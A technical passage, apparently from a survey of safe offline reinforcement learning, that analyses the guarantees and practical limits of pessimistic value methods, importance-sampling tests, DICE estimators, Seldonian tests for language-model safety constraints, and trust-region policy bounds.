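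The second term doesn't shrink with more data. If the two squared errors add up to 0.01, the term is 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.99$. Xie and colleagues set the version-space threshold at $139V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n$ plus a multiple of the realizability error, which has to be known in advance. No squared Bellman error can exceed $V_{\max}^2$, so for the million-parameter network above, the version space excludes no functions until there are about 3 billion transitions.

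No one can search all policies this way in practice either. Xie and colleagues also give an algorithm, PSPI, that alternates between finding a pessimistic value function and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values. Its error falls as $n^{-1/5}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. *OPRIDE* (2026), a paper on offline learning from preferences, uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as its base algorithm.

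### Pessimism about the improvement

A pessimistic estimate of the return can mislead if it is too low for good policies and about right for poor ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the difference from the baseline instead. Their algorithm, ATAC, has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a value function. For each policy, the critic is the function that minimises

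$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal T^\pi f)^2\big].$$

The first term is the predicted advantage of the new policy over the recorded actions, and $\beta\ge0$ sets how closely the critic must satisfy the Bellman equation. The actor is the policy that maximises the first term, given its critic.

The safety proof uses the performance difference identity with the policies swapped, so that the occupancy comes from the baseline and the values from the new policy:

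$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\pi$, the critic can choose it, and its Bellman error is zero. The critic minimises the sum of the predicted advantage and a Bellman error term, so this sum is at most the true advantage, which is its value at $Q^\pi$. Since the Bellman term can't be negative, the predicted advantage is also at most the true one. The baseline's predicted advantage is zero for every critic, so the policy with the highest predicted advantage has a predicted advantage of at least zero, and its true return is no lower than the baseline's.

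Suppose the data show the robot only staying at the depot, and a candidate policy crosses. If the critic assigns crossing the value $x$ and satisfies the Bellman equation on the data, staying has value $1+0.9x$. The predicted advantage of crossing is then $0.1x-1$, which is lowest at $x=0$, where it is −1. Staying has an advantage of 0, so it ranks higher. It still ranks higher if $\beta=0$, when the critic can violate the Bellman equation and assign 0 to crossing and 20 to staying.

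Cheng and colleagues' proposition holds for every $\beta\ge0$ without completeness or coverage of the new policy. It assumes exact realizability for all candidate policies, a baseline among the candidates, unlimited data and an exact solution. With finite data, the guarantee also needs completeness, because the algorithm has to estimate the Bellman error. The estimated error of $Q^\pi$ is then no longer exactly zero, and $\beta$ multiplies it, so a very large $\beta$ weakens the guarantee. Doing much better than the baseline still requires a good choice of $\beta$. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at zero and raising it gradually while testing the policies in the real environment.

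The deep version trains actor and critic networks by stochastic gradient steps at different speeds. It replaces the estimated Bellman error with a surrogate loss designed for stability. In the most favourable of four plots from standard simulated control tasks, it beat the baseline for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The plots show the middle half of ten training runs. They are reasonable evidence that $\beta$ needs little tuning, but they do not show how the worst 1% of runs perform.

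Jiang and Xie, both co-authors of ATAC, write in their survey that the algorithm's practical updates break the theoretical guarantees. In theory, the critic is chosen as a whole, so pessimism at the start can lower values at later steps. The usual network updates instead work backwards and settle the later values before they reach the start. The survey also describes optimising a separate policy network efficiently with a guarantee as an open problem, because improving the network's actions in one state can worsen them in another.

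### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and others introduced in 2020, adds a simpler penalty to ordinary value fitting. The penalty is a weight $\alpha$ times the difference between the average value of the policy's actions and the average value of the recorded actions. In a table, with the squared fitting error halved, setting the derivative to zero gives the update

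$$f_{k+1}(s,a)=\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi f_k(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\hat{\mathcal T}^\pi$ is the Bellman operator estimated from the data. Averaged over the policy's actions, the subtraction is $\alpha\,\chi(s)$, with $\chi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2/\pi_b(a\mid s)-1$. This is zero if the policy copies the baseline and positive otherwise.

The lower-bound theorem bounds the value of each state under the policy, provided $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. An $\alpha$ that satisfies $\alpha\,\chi(s)\ge\gamma eV_{\max}$ in every state is sufficient, where $e$ is the row error from the tabular proofs. A policy that maximises the penalised return then can't fall far below the baseline, because the baseline's penalty is zero.

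The required weight depends heavily on the policy. Suppose the robot's baseline crosses 10% of the time and the rows for the depot have an error of up to 0.5, so that $\gamma eV_{\max}=9$. For a policy that always crosses, $\chi=9$ and $\alpha=1$ is enough at the depot. For one that crosses 20% of the time, $\chi$ is only 0.11 and $\alpha$ must be 81. If the policy copies the baseline in some state, no weight makes up for sampling error there. (A version of the penalty that leaves out the recorded actions avoids this, but is more pessimistic.)

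Users typically set $\alpha$ to a constant between about 1 and 10, or adjust it during training to keep the penalty near a target. Neither choice uses visit counts. The common implementation also replaces the average over the policy's actions with a soft maximum over all actions. The more basic problem is that a network can't apply the tabular update. For example, if two state-action pairs have features 1 and −1 and share a single weight, lowering one pair's value raises the other's by the same amount. Xie and colleagues describe CQL's theory as sound for tables and its extension to function approximation as heuristic.

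### Stopping after one step

All these methods evaluate policies that didn't collect the data. In 2021, Brandfonbrener and others tested a simpler method in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They estimated the baseline's action values, then improved the policy once while keeping it close to the baseline. On many tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, this matched or beat the published scores of methods that evaluate and improve repeatedly. It was also less sensitive to its settings. Brandfonbrener and others attribute the repeated methods' weakness to errors in evaluating new policies, which each further round of optimisation can exploit.

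The theory above fits this explanation. The baseline's data cover the baseline with a coefficient of 1, while the coefficient for later policies may be much larger. The repaired Soft-SPIBB algorithm has the same advantage, since its proof uses only the baseline's action values. Taking a single step still doesn't guarantee safety, because the performance difference identity weights those values by the new policy's occupancy.

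Stopping after one step of improvement can also miss large gains. Suppose the robot's baseline stays at the depot and would idle in the far district. Crossing has a value of 0 under this baseline, so the first step changes idling to serving in the far district but keeps the robot at the depot, where its return is 10. In a second step, crossing would have a value of 18, so the robot would cross. Brandfonbrener and others found that repeated improvement did better when a random policy had collected the data, where one would expect wide coverage and a poor baseline.

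### What the data can confirm

Anyone can compute the feature covariance $\Sigma$ from the data and check whether it covers every direction. Xie and colleagues contrast this with density-based coverage, which they call unverifiable. The coefficient $C_\pi$ depends on where the new policy would lead, which in turn depends on the unknown dynamics. Only the baseline's coverage is known without further checks, because the baseline collected the data. But a good covariance only helps if the function class is complete. In Wang and colleagues' example, the covariance is perfect but doesn't help because the class is not complete.

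Realizability is hard to confirm even when there are only two candidate functions and one is guaranteed to be exactly $Q^\pi$. Jiang and Xie point out that the standard estimators can't tell which one it is, because they need an additional class that contains the updates of both. BVFT avoids needing this class by grouping state-action pairs whose values are similar under both functions. With values up to 20 and a grid size of 1, there are about 400 groups, however many states there are. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the policy in the grouped problem, which is harder to interpret than ordinary coverage. A 2025 method by Liu and others, based on least squares, is simpler, but its condition is also hard to interpret when the data come from a different policy.

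Checking completeness is circular in the same way, because testing whether an update lies in $\mathcal F$ requires estimating the update, usually with another function class that needs the same assumption. Checking is easier in deterministic environments, where a single recorded transition gives the exact update at that state-action pair. A large Bellman error there proves that a particular function is wrong, but a small one shows only that the function is consistent where there are data. The network that valued crossing at 18 and idling at 20 was consistent in this sense, but the data contained no idle step against which to check the value of 20.

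## Occupancy estimates, importance weights and tests of a finished policy

The proofs so far concern how an algorithm learns, so each depends on details of the algorithm, such as its visit counts or function class. A guarantee can also come from testing the finished policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) allows any learning method to propose a new policy and uses separate data to decide whether it may replace the baseline.

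### One candidate and one test

The user chooses a minimum acceptable return $\rho_-$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. The algorithm uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy. It then uses the test set to compute a lower bound that exceeds the candidate's true return with probability at most $\delta$. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

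The guarantee holds because a policy with a return below $\rho_-$ can pass only if its lower bound is above its true return, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This is true for any training method, even if a value network diverges, although the candidate will then probably be poor and fail the test.

The test trajectories come from the baseline, so the bound has to correct for the candidate's different choices. Thomas and colleagues use importance sampling, where the weight of a trajectory $\tau$ is the product of its importance ratios:

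$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. So $w(\tau)$ is how many times more likely the candidate is to produce that trajectory, and the expected weighted return equals the candidate's return. This argument doesn't depend on the number of states, and it holds even if the agent doesn't observe the full state.

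However, the argument requires the baseline's true action probabilities. If the recorded probability of the chosen action were 2% too low at every step, the weight would be 2.7 times too large after 50 steps. The trajectories must also be independent, and the environment must stay the same between recording and deployment. The returns need known limits, which Thomas and colleagues use to rescale them to between 0 and 1. The error bound of $\delta$ holds only if the test data are used for a single candidate. Anyone who tests two candidates on the same data and accepts whichever passes may err with probability up to $2\delta$.

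Poor coverage, which can invalidate the value-based guarantees, only makes this test stricter. If the delivery robot's baseline never crosses the bridge, every recorded trajectory has zero weight under a candidate that always crosses. The candidate's lower bound then can't exceed zero, so it fails the test.

In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set $\rho_-$ to an empirical estimate of the baseline's return, and the test does not account for error in that estimate. If the estimate is 0.03 too low, a policy 0.03 worse than the baseline can pass even if the bound holds.

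### Safe and semi-safe bounds

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the weighted returns. A few of them can be enormous, so Thomas and colleagues cap each one at a cutoff $c$, which gives $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. With $\bar Y$ as the average of the capped values and $s$ as their standard deviation, the lower bound is

$$\bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Capping the returns cannot raise their expected value, so a lower bound on the expected value of the capped returns also holds for the original ones. The algorithm chooses the cap $c$ using a twentieth of the test data and computes the bound from the rest.

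Thomas and colleagues also try two tighter bounds. Student's t-test assumes the sample mean is normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the recorded values with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting means. They call an algorithm that uses either bound "semi-safe", because it would be safe except for a false but reasonable assumption.

One comparison of the bounds used samples from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. Over 100,000 trials for each sample size, the concentration bound at 95% confidence never failed. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time with small samples and approached 5% with large ones, while the bootstrap's failure rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

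A long upper tail makes a lower bound safer, because a sample that misses the tail gives too low an average, but rare losses have the opposite effect. Suppose a policy earns 1 in 99% of its trajectories and 0 in the rest, and we test it on 50 of its own trajectories, so that every weight is 1. With probability 60%, all 50 returns equal 1. The t-test and resampling then both give a lower bound of exactly 1, because the sampled returns are identical. Both bounds therefore exceed the true return of 0.99 in 60% of cases, although they are meant to do so in at most 5%. For the same sample, the concentration bound with $c=1$ gives 0.82.

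That caution requires more data. On Mountain Car, a standard continuous-state task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the test using the concentration bound never accepted a new policy with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy reduced the number of trajectories needed to 400. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

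Most of the published learning curves come from a repeated version of the algorithm, which deploys each accepted policy, collects more data and tests again. Thomas and colleagues analyse a version that discards the test data whenever it accepts a policy, but they plot one that keeps the data. In the plotted version, the old test data influence which policy collects the next training data, and therefore which candidate is chosen next. The same test data are then used to test that candidate. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the concentration bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the effect. They observed no false acceptances on a gridworld or in a digital marketing simulation built from company data, and fewer than 0.6% on Mountain Car. However, the marketing curves average only ten runs, and ten runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% per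 run.

### The cost of multiplying ratios

The test stays valid for long trajectories, but it soon stops accepting anything. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the new policy uses 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio at each step is then 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its mean is 1, as it should be, and its mean square is

$$0.5\times1.5^2+0.5\times0.5^2=1.25.$$

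If the choices are independent, the mean squares multiply, and after 50 steps the weight has a mean square of $1.25^{50}\approx70{,}000$. Even if every trajectory had a return of 1, we would need about 28 million of them to estimate the new policy's return with a standard error of 0.05.

This is because the old policy rarely behaves like the new one for 50 steps in a row. About half of the new policy's trajectories contain the first action at least 38 times, but only one in 6,500 of the old policy's trajectories does. The most common kind of trajectory in the data has 25 of each action and a weight of 0.0008.

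With a cutoff of 10, the expected capped weight is 0.175 instead of 1. With 1,000 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, the two correction terms subtract about 0.09 each, so a policy with a true return of 1 gets a lower bound of about 0. The best cutoff raises this bound to about 0.04. The gridworld in Thomas and colleagues' experiments had at most ten steps, and over ten steps the same change of policy gives a mean squared weight of 9.3.

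Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe their work on recommendation systems at Adobe in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*. In most of it, they reduced the variance by weighting each reward only by the importance ratios up to that step. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, so the estimate remains unbiased. This helps most when rewards come early. They used the resulting bounds to choose among policies for advertising to returning website visitors, with random forests in place of a table. Their validation and test data came from visitors who had received random offers, so the action probabilities were known.

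Importance sampling also affects which policies get accepted. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, point out that the estimates vary least for candidates close to the policy that collected the data, so these candidates pass more easily than equally good ones that behave differently. Cohen and colleagues suggest deploying several different accepted policies to collect the next dataset. Their method uses the t-test, so it is semi-safe in Thomas and colleagues' sense.

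### A ratio of occupancies

Jiang and Xie use a problem with one state and two actions to show that the exponential growth with trajectory length is avoidable. The state never changes, so past actions don't affect the next reward, but importance sampling still weights whole histories. The ratio of how often the two policies use each action is 1.5 or 0.5, however long the trajectory is. Its mean square is 1.25, so 500 independent transitions are enough to estimate an average reward between 0 and 1 with a standard error of at most 0.05.

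Marginalised importance sampling extends this idea to many states. With $\mu$ again as the data distribution, the weight is the occupancy ratio $w^\pi(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, and

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[w^\pi(s,a)\,r\big].$$

Suppose half of the robot's data are crossings and half are steps spent serving orders in the far district. The policy that crosses and then serves has occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9 for these pairs, so the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8. The formula gives $(0.5\times0.2\times0+0.5\times1.8\times2)/0.1=18$, which is correct.

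Nobody has run the new policy, so the ratio has to come from a consistency condition. Each discounted visit to a pair is either at the start of a trajectory or follows a visit to another pair. So for every function $f$ of states and actions,

$$\mathbb E_\mu\big[w^\pi(s,a)\,(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',a'))\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[f(s_0,a_0)\big],$$

where the new policy chooses $a_0$ and $a'$. In a table, we can take one $f$ for each pair, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and solve the resulting linear equations.

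With function approximation, a DICE estimator (from "distribution correction estimation") trains two functions against each other. One represents the ratio $w$. The other, called the critic, represents $f$ and tries to expose violations of the condition. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, write the problem as

$$(1-\gamma)J(\pi)=\min_f\max_{w\ge0}\Big\{(1-\gamma)\mathbb E[f(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)(r+\gamma f(s',a')-f(s,a))\big]\Big\}.$$

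The objective is minimized over $f$ and maximized over $w$. At the solution, a saddle point, $f$ equals $Q^\pi$ and $w$ equals the occupancy ratio. The objective doesn't use baseline probabilities. Because the Bellman error isn't squared, one recorded next state per transition is enough to estimate it without bias. This avoids the variance correction that made the value-based methods require completeness.

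### When the two classes are wrong

Suppose training stops at some pair $w$ and $f$, and we use the expression in braces, divided by $1-\gamma$, as an estimate of the return. Even with unlimited data, the estimate is off by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(w-w^\pi)\,(\mathcal T^\pi f-f)\big].$$

The error is zero if either function is exactly right. Otherwise it is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors, divided by $1-\gamma$. If the ratio is off by 0.2 and the Bellman error is 0.5, the estimate can be wrong by 1 at $\gamma=0.9$. More data will not reduce this error if the function classes contain no better approximations. Neither factor can be measured directly from the records.

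A critic class that is too small can leave the ratio almost undetermined. If the robot's critic can represent only constants, the condition only requires the weights to average 1. The correct weights of 0.2 and 1.8 satisfy it, but so do weights of 1 and 1, which give a return of 10, weights of 2 and 0, which give 0, and weights of 0 and 2, which give 20. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) describes a standard assumption that rules this out, which is that the critic class contains, up to scaling, the violation produced by every candidate ratio. This assumption resembles Bellman completeness and can be similarly hard to satisfy.

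Van der Laan and Kallus propose a method without a critic. In each round, it moves the current guess of the occupancy one step forward under the new policy, mixes in the starting distribution and fits a new ratio to the result. The forward step shrinks the guess's Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from the true occupancy by a factor of $\gamma$. The fit minimises the same divergence, so it can't undo that progress if the class contains the true ratio. By contrast, the least-squares fit in the two-state example minimised a different measure of error from the one the Bellman operator shrinks, and so could magnify the error.

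This removes the completeness assumption, but the proof requires the set of possible log-ratios to be convex, which it generally isn't for a neural network. The proof also assumes an exact fit in every round and leaves several constants unspecified. The theorem therefore gives a rate of convergence but no number to compare with $\rho_-$.

The occupancy ratio doesn't exist for pairs that the data never contain, so Van der Laan and Kallus stop counting rewards at the first such pair. If the robot's data include crossings but nothing from the far district, the estimated return of crossing and serving is 0, a valid lower bound on the true return of 18. This procedure can't overestimate the return if rewards are nonnegative and the classifier that decides which pairs are covered makes no mistakes.

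### Intervals from CoinDICE

Dai and colleagues turn the saddle point into a confidence interval. Its endpoints are the lowest and highest returns they can get by reweighting the records, with the weights kept within a distance $\xi/n$ of equal weighting. For a 95% interval, $\xi$ is 3.84, and they prove that its probability of containing the true return approaches 95% as the amount of data grows.

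That theorem covers only sampling error. For their analysis, Dai and colleagues assume that the critic can represent $Q^\pi$ exactly. They also prove that if the critic misses $Q^\pi$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the estimate of $(1-\gamma)J$ can be too high by up to $2\varepsilon$ but is never too low. Overestimates are dangerous in a safety test because they can let an unsafe policy pass. At $\gamma=0.9$ with an error of 0.5, the return can be overestimated by up to 10, which is as much as the robot's baseline earns.

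A second theorem covers finite datasets but requires a much larger $\xi$. Even with 10,000 records, the smallest possible function classes and one unspecified constant set to zero, the formula gives $\xi$ of about 450 instead of 3.84. The width grows roughly with the square root of $\xi$, so the interval would be more than ten times as wide. Dai and colleagues call this bound conservative and use the asymptotic interval in their experiments.

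They tested it on two small problems with discrete states, using 200 datasets per setting. The intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling, and the share that contained the true return was closer to the intended level. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, they used a neural network. They note that learning the critic's features along with its weights breaks the conditions of the asymptotic theorem, though the finite-sample result still applies. They measured coverage there against the median estimate of a large ensemble of networks trained on the same kind of data, not against the arm's actual return, so an interval could contain that median and still miss the policy's true return. Even by this measure, coverage was below the intended level, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the saddle point.

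### Estimates compared with actual returns

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) compared the main methods on simulated control tasks with 10 to 96 policies each. They obtained the true returns by running every policy for at least 1,000 episodes. No method came close to perfect on absolute error, ranking the policies or picking the best one.

One group of tasks had broad data and policies trained on those same data. In this group, learned models of the environment and fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits a network to Bellman targets for a fixed policy, clearly beat importance sampling and DICE. The other group had narrower data and policies trained separately. The rank correlation between estimated and true returns fell from 0.69 in the first group to 0.25 in the second. This drop is consistent with the importance of coverage in the theory,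 though the tasks also differed in other ways.

The kind of error matters for safety too. On some tasks where one version of fitted Q-evaluation did badly, it severely overestimated poor policies. A learned model that did badly gave all policies similar values. In mazes where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a distant goal, only importance sampling consistently ranked policies better than chance, and no method had a small absolute error.

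Later comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021) reports that ordinary temporal-difference learning with a deep network beat two DICE methods in every simulated control environment tested. On Atari games, the deep value estimates were stable but biased. In *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), fitted Q-evaluation diverged on several standard datasets, including ones for hopping and walking robots. Methods called DICE also estimate different quantities. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that one version's weights correct only for the choice of action within each state, so estimating a return also requires correcting for how often the policy reaches that state.

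Someone with only a dataset also has to choose among these estimators and their settings. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, compare fitted value functions by using the differences between them as critics. On a hopping robot, their simplest version was often more accurate than the least-squares tournament that Liu and others proposed in 2025, and it was competitive on Fu and colleagues' benchmark. Under a condition on the Bellman operator or with estimated occupancy ratios, the paper's theorem guarantees a choice close to the best candidate, but that choice will still be wrong if all the candidates are.

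These comparisons mostly score point estimates. *STITCH-OPE* (2025), for example, uses average error, rank correlation and the loss from picking the wrong policy. None of these metrics measures how often a method's stated lower bound exceeds the true return, which is the information needed for a safety test.

### Six hundred episodes

Fu and colleagues could check the estimates because they could run the policies. Running a policy also gives a much simpler guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $n$ independent episodes exceeds the true return by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

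$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 600 episodes are enough to make the average return minus 0.05 a 95% lower bound on the expected return, whatever the network size or episode length. This requires no coverage, completeness or normality assumption. The two-sided version, which Jiang and Xie give, requires 738 episodes.

Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 15,000 episodes. Testing more candidates adds far fewer episodes per policy. If a developer tests 20 policies at the original margin and wants at most a 5% chance that any of the bounds fails, each policy needs about 1,200 episodes. A comparison with the baseline also requires knowing the baseline's return, or estimating it with its own margin.

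This test requires running an untested policy 600 times, which learning from a fixed dataset was supposed to avoid. Using a simulator removes the danger, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator. The bound also covers only the average return, so it doesn't rule out occasional disasters. We can bound their frequency directly by counting them. If none occur in 600 episodes, we can be 95% confident that they occur in at most 0.5% of episodes.

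### Seldonian tests for language models

The same kind of test works for any measurable constraint. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduces the term "Seldonian" for algorithms with such high-probability guarantees, and "quasi-Seldonian" for those that rely on approximations like the t-test. The policy improvement method from 2015 is an early example, with a minimum return as its constraint. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a policy that somebody else has trained, because it can reject that policy but can't make it safer.

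*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models. The method trains one network to score how helpful an answer is and another, the cost model, to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to maximise helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on the average cost. The finished model answers held-out prompts, and a t-test checks whether its average cost is below a threshold. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns no solution. Because the answers come from the finished model itself, the test needs no importance weights, and the proof doesn't depend on the language model's size.

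The theorem assumes that the average cost is normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality could replace this assumption if costs were bounded. The margin would be small enough to use here, at about 0.7 points for costs limited to a range of 40 points, 4,000 test prompts and $\delta=0.1$.

A more serious problem is that zero cost need not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, although the main safety experiment uses zero as its threshold. The cost model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared, giving the more harmful one a higher score. Its training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every cost leaves the loss unchanged. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, has extra loss terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but Chittepu and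 colleagues leave these out. Even if zero did mark the boundary, the constraint would limit only the average cost. If nine answers in ten have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −1.3 and the model satisfies the constraint.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=0.1$, no unsafe model passed the safety test. Zero failures in 30 independent trials rule out a failure rate above 9.5% at 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10% limit. However, the trials resampled the same data, and the test never rejected a candidate. The trials also used the cost model to determine which models counted as unsafe. In a separate comparison on 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

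The guarantee also assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts rare in training may become common.

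## From guaranteed improvement steps to trust-region algorithms

A test at the end of training can reject a bad policy, but some systems have to act in the real world while they learn, so every intermediate policy matters. Another line of research limits the size of each update and tries to prove in advance that the update cannot lower the return. No data exist yet on the new policy's occupancy, but if the old and new policies choose nearly the same actions, their occupancies can't differ much, so the old data are still informative about the new policy.

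### Mixing in a little of a new policy

In conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford take a candidate policy $\pi'$ that looks better than the current policy $\pi$ and follow it only some of the time:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

Take the delivery robot's worst candidate, which crosses the bridge and then idles. Adopting it completely loses the baseline's whole return of 10. With a mixing weight $\alpha$, the return from the depot is

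$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1+18\alpha)}{0.1+0.9\alpha}.$$

This is 12.4 at $\alpha=0.05$, peaks at 13.4 near $\alpha=0.14$ and drops below 10 only when $\alpha$ exceeds 4/9. Mixing in a small amount of a disastrous policy helps because the robot can gain from crossing after one departure from the old policy, while losing from idling takes two. For small $\alpha$, the gain is therefore proportional to $\alpha$ and the loss to $\alpha^2$.

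Kakade and Langford's theorem makes this precise. Let $\mathbb A$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

In the proof, the agent has taken no action from $\pi'$ before step $t$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^t$. In that case, its state at step $t$ has the same distribution as under $\pi$, and the old average is correct. Otherwise, the old average is wrong by at most $2\epsilon$. For the robot, $\mathbb A$ and $\epsilon$ are both 8, so with $\alpha=0.05$ the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.5, compared with a true gain of 2.4.

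This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. The candidate can be chosen by regression, and the regression error has to be small only on average over visited states, whereas the older bound for greedy policies requires a small error in every state. The full algorithm estimates $\mathbb A$ from fresh trajectories before each update and stops when the estimate is too small. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tolerance is 0.1 in average reward per step, and the whole run may fail with probability 5%. The algorithm then makes at most 7,200 updates and, by Hoeffding's inequality, needs about 360,000 trajectories per update.

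The guarantee covers the return from a "restart distribution", a distribution over starting states that the designer chooses. Kakade and Langford use restarts because ordinary exploration can take far too long. Their example is a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A random policy needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero. They add that an update can't in general improve both the return from the restart distribution and the return from the real starting state. A robot that always starts at the depot may therefore not benefit from a guarantee about other starting points.

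The mixture is also awkward to represent with neural networks. After a thousand updates, the current policy is a blend of the initial policy and a thousand candidates. Compressing this blend into a single network adds a fitting error that the theorem doesn't cover. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) still describes conservative policy iteration as having no function-approximation variant that keeps the guarantee for each step.

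### The trust-region bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, removed the mixture. Their theorem covers any two policies, and it measures the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$. The surrogate is the prediction that we get by using the old occupancy in the performance difference identity:

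$$L_\pi(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

With $\epsilon$ now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, the theorem is

$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof replaces the mixing weight with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. Let $\alpha$ be its largest value in any state. The two policies' random choices can be coupled so that they pick the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at every step. The new policy's expected advantage in any state is then at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in absolute value, because actions on which the policies agree contribute nothing. The policies can be in different states at step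 $t$ only if they have already disagreed, which happens with probability at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. The error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4\alpha\epsilon\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)$. The discounted sum of these errors is at most $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, and $\alpha^2$ is never larger than the largest KL divergence.

Both sides of the theorem's inequality equal $J(\pi)$ when the policy doesn't change, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above $J(\pi)$ is an improvement. Repeating this step gives returns that never fall.

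With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600. Shifting a share $\alpha$ of the probability in every state can raise the surrogate by at most $200\alpha$, while the penalty in the total-variation form of the bound is $39{,}600\,\alpha^2$. Even if the surrogate rises by this maximum, the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.25, when the update moves a quarter of one per cent of the probability in each state. Above half of one per cent, the theorem guarantees no gain. Schulman and colleagues write that the steps would be very small in practice, so they built a different algorithm, TRPO.

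### Five substitutions

TRPO departs from the theorem in four ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and others introduced in 2017 as a simpler successor, adds a fifth.

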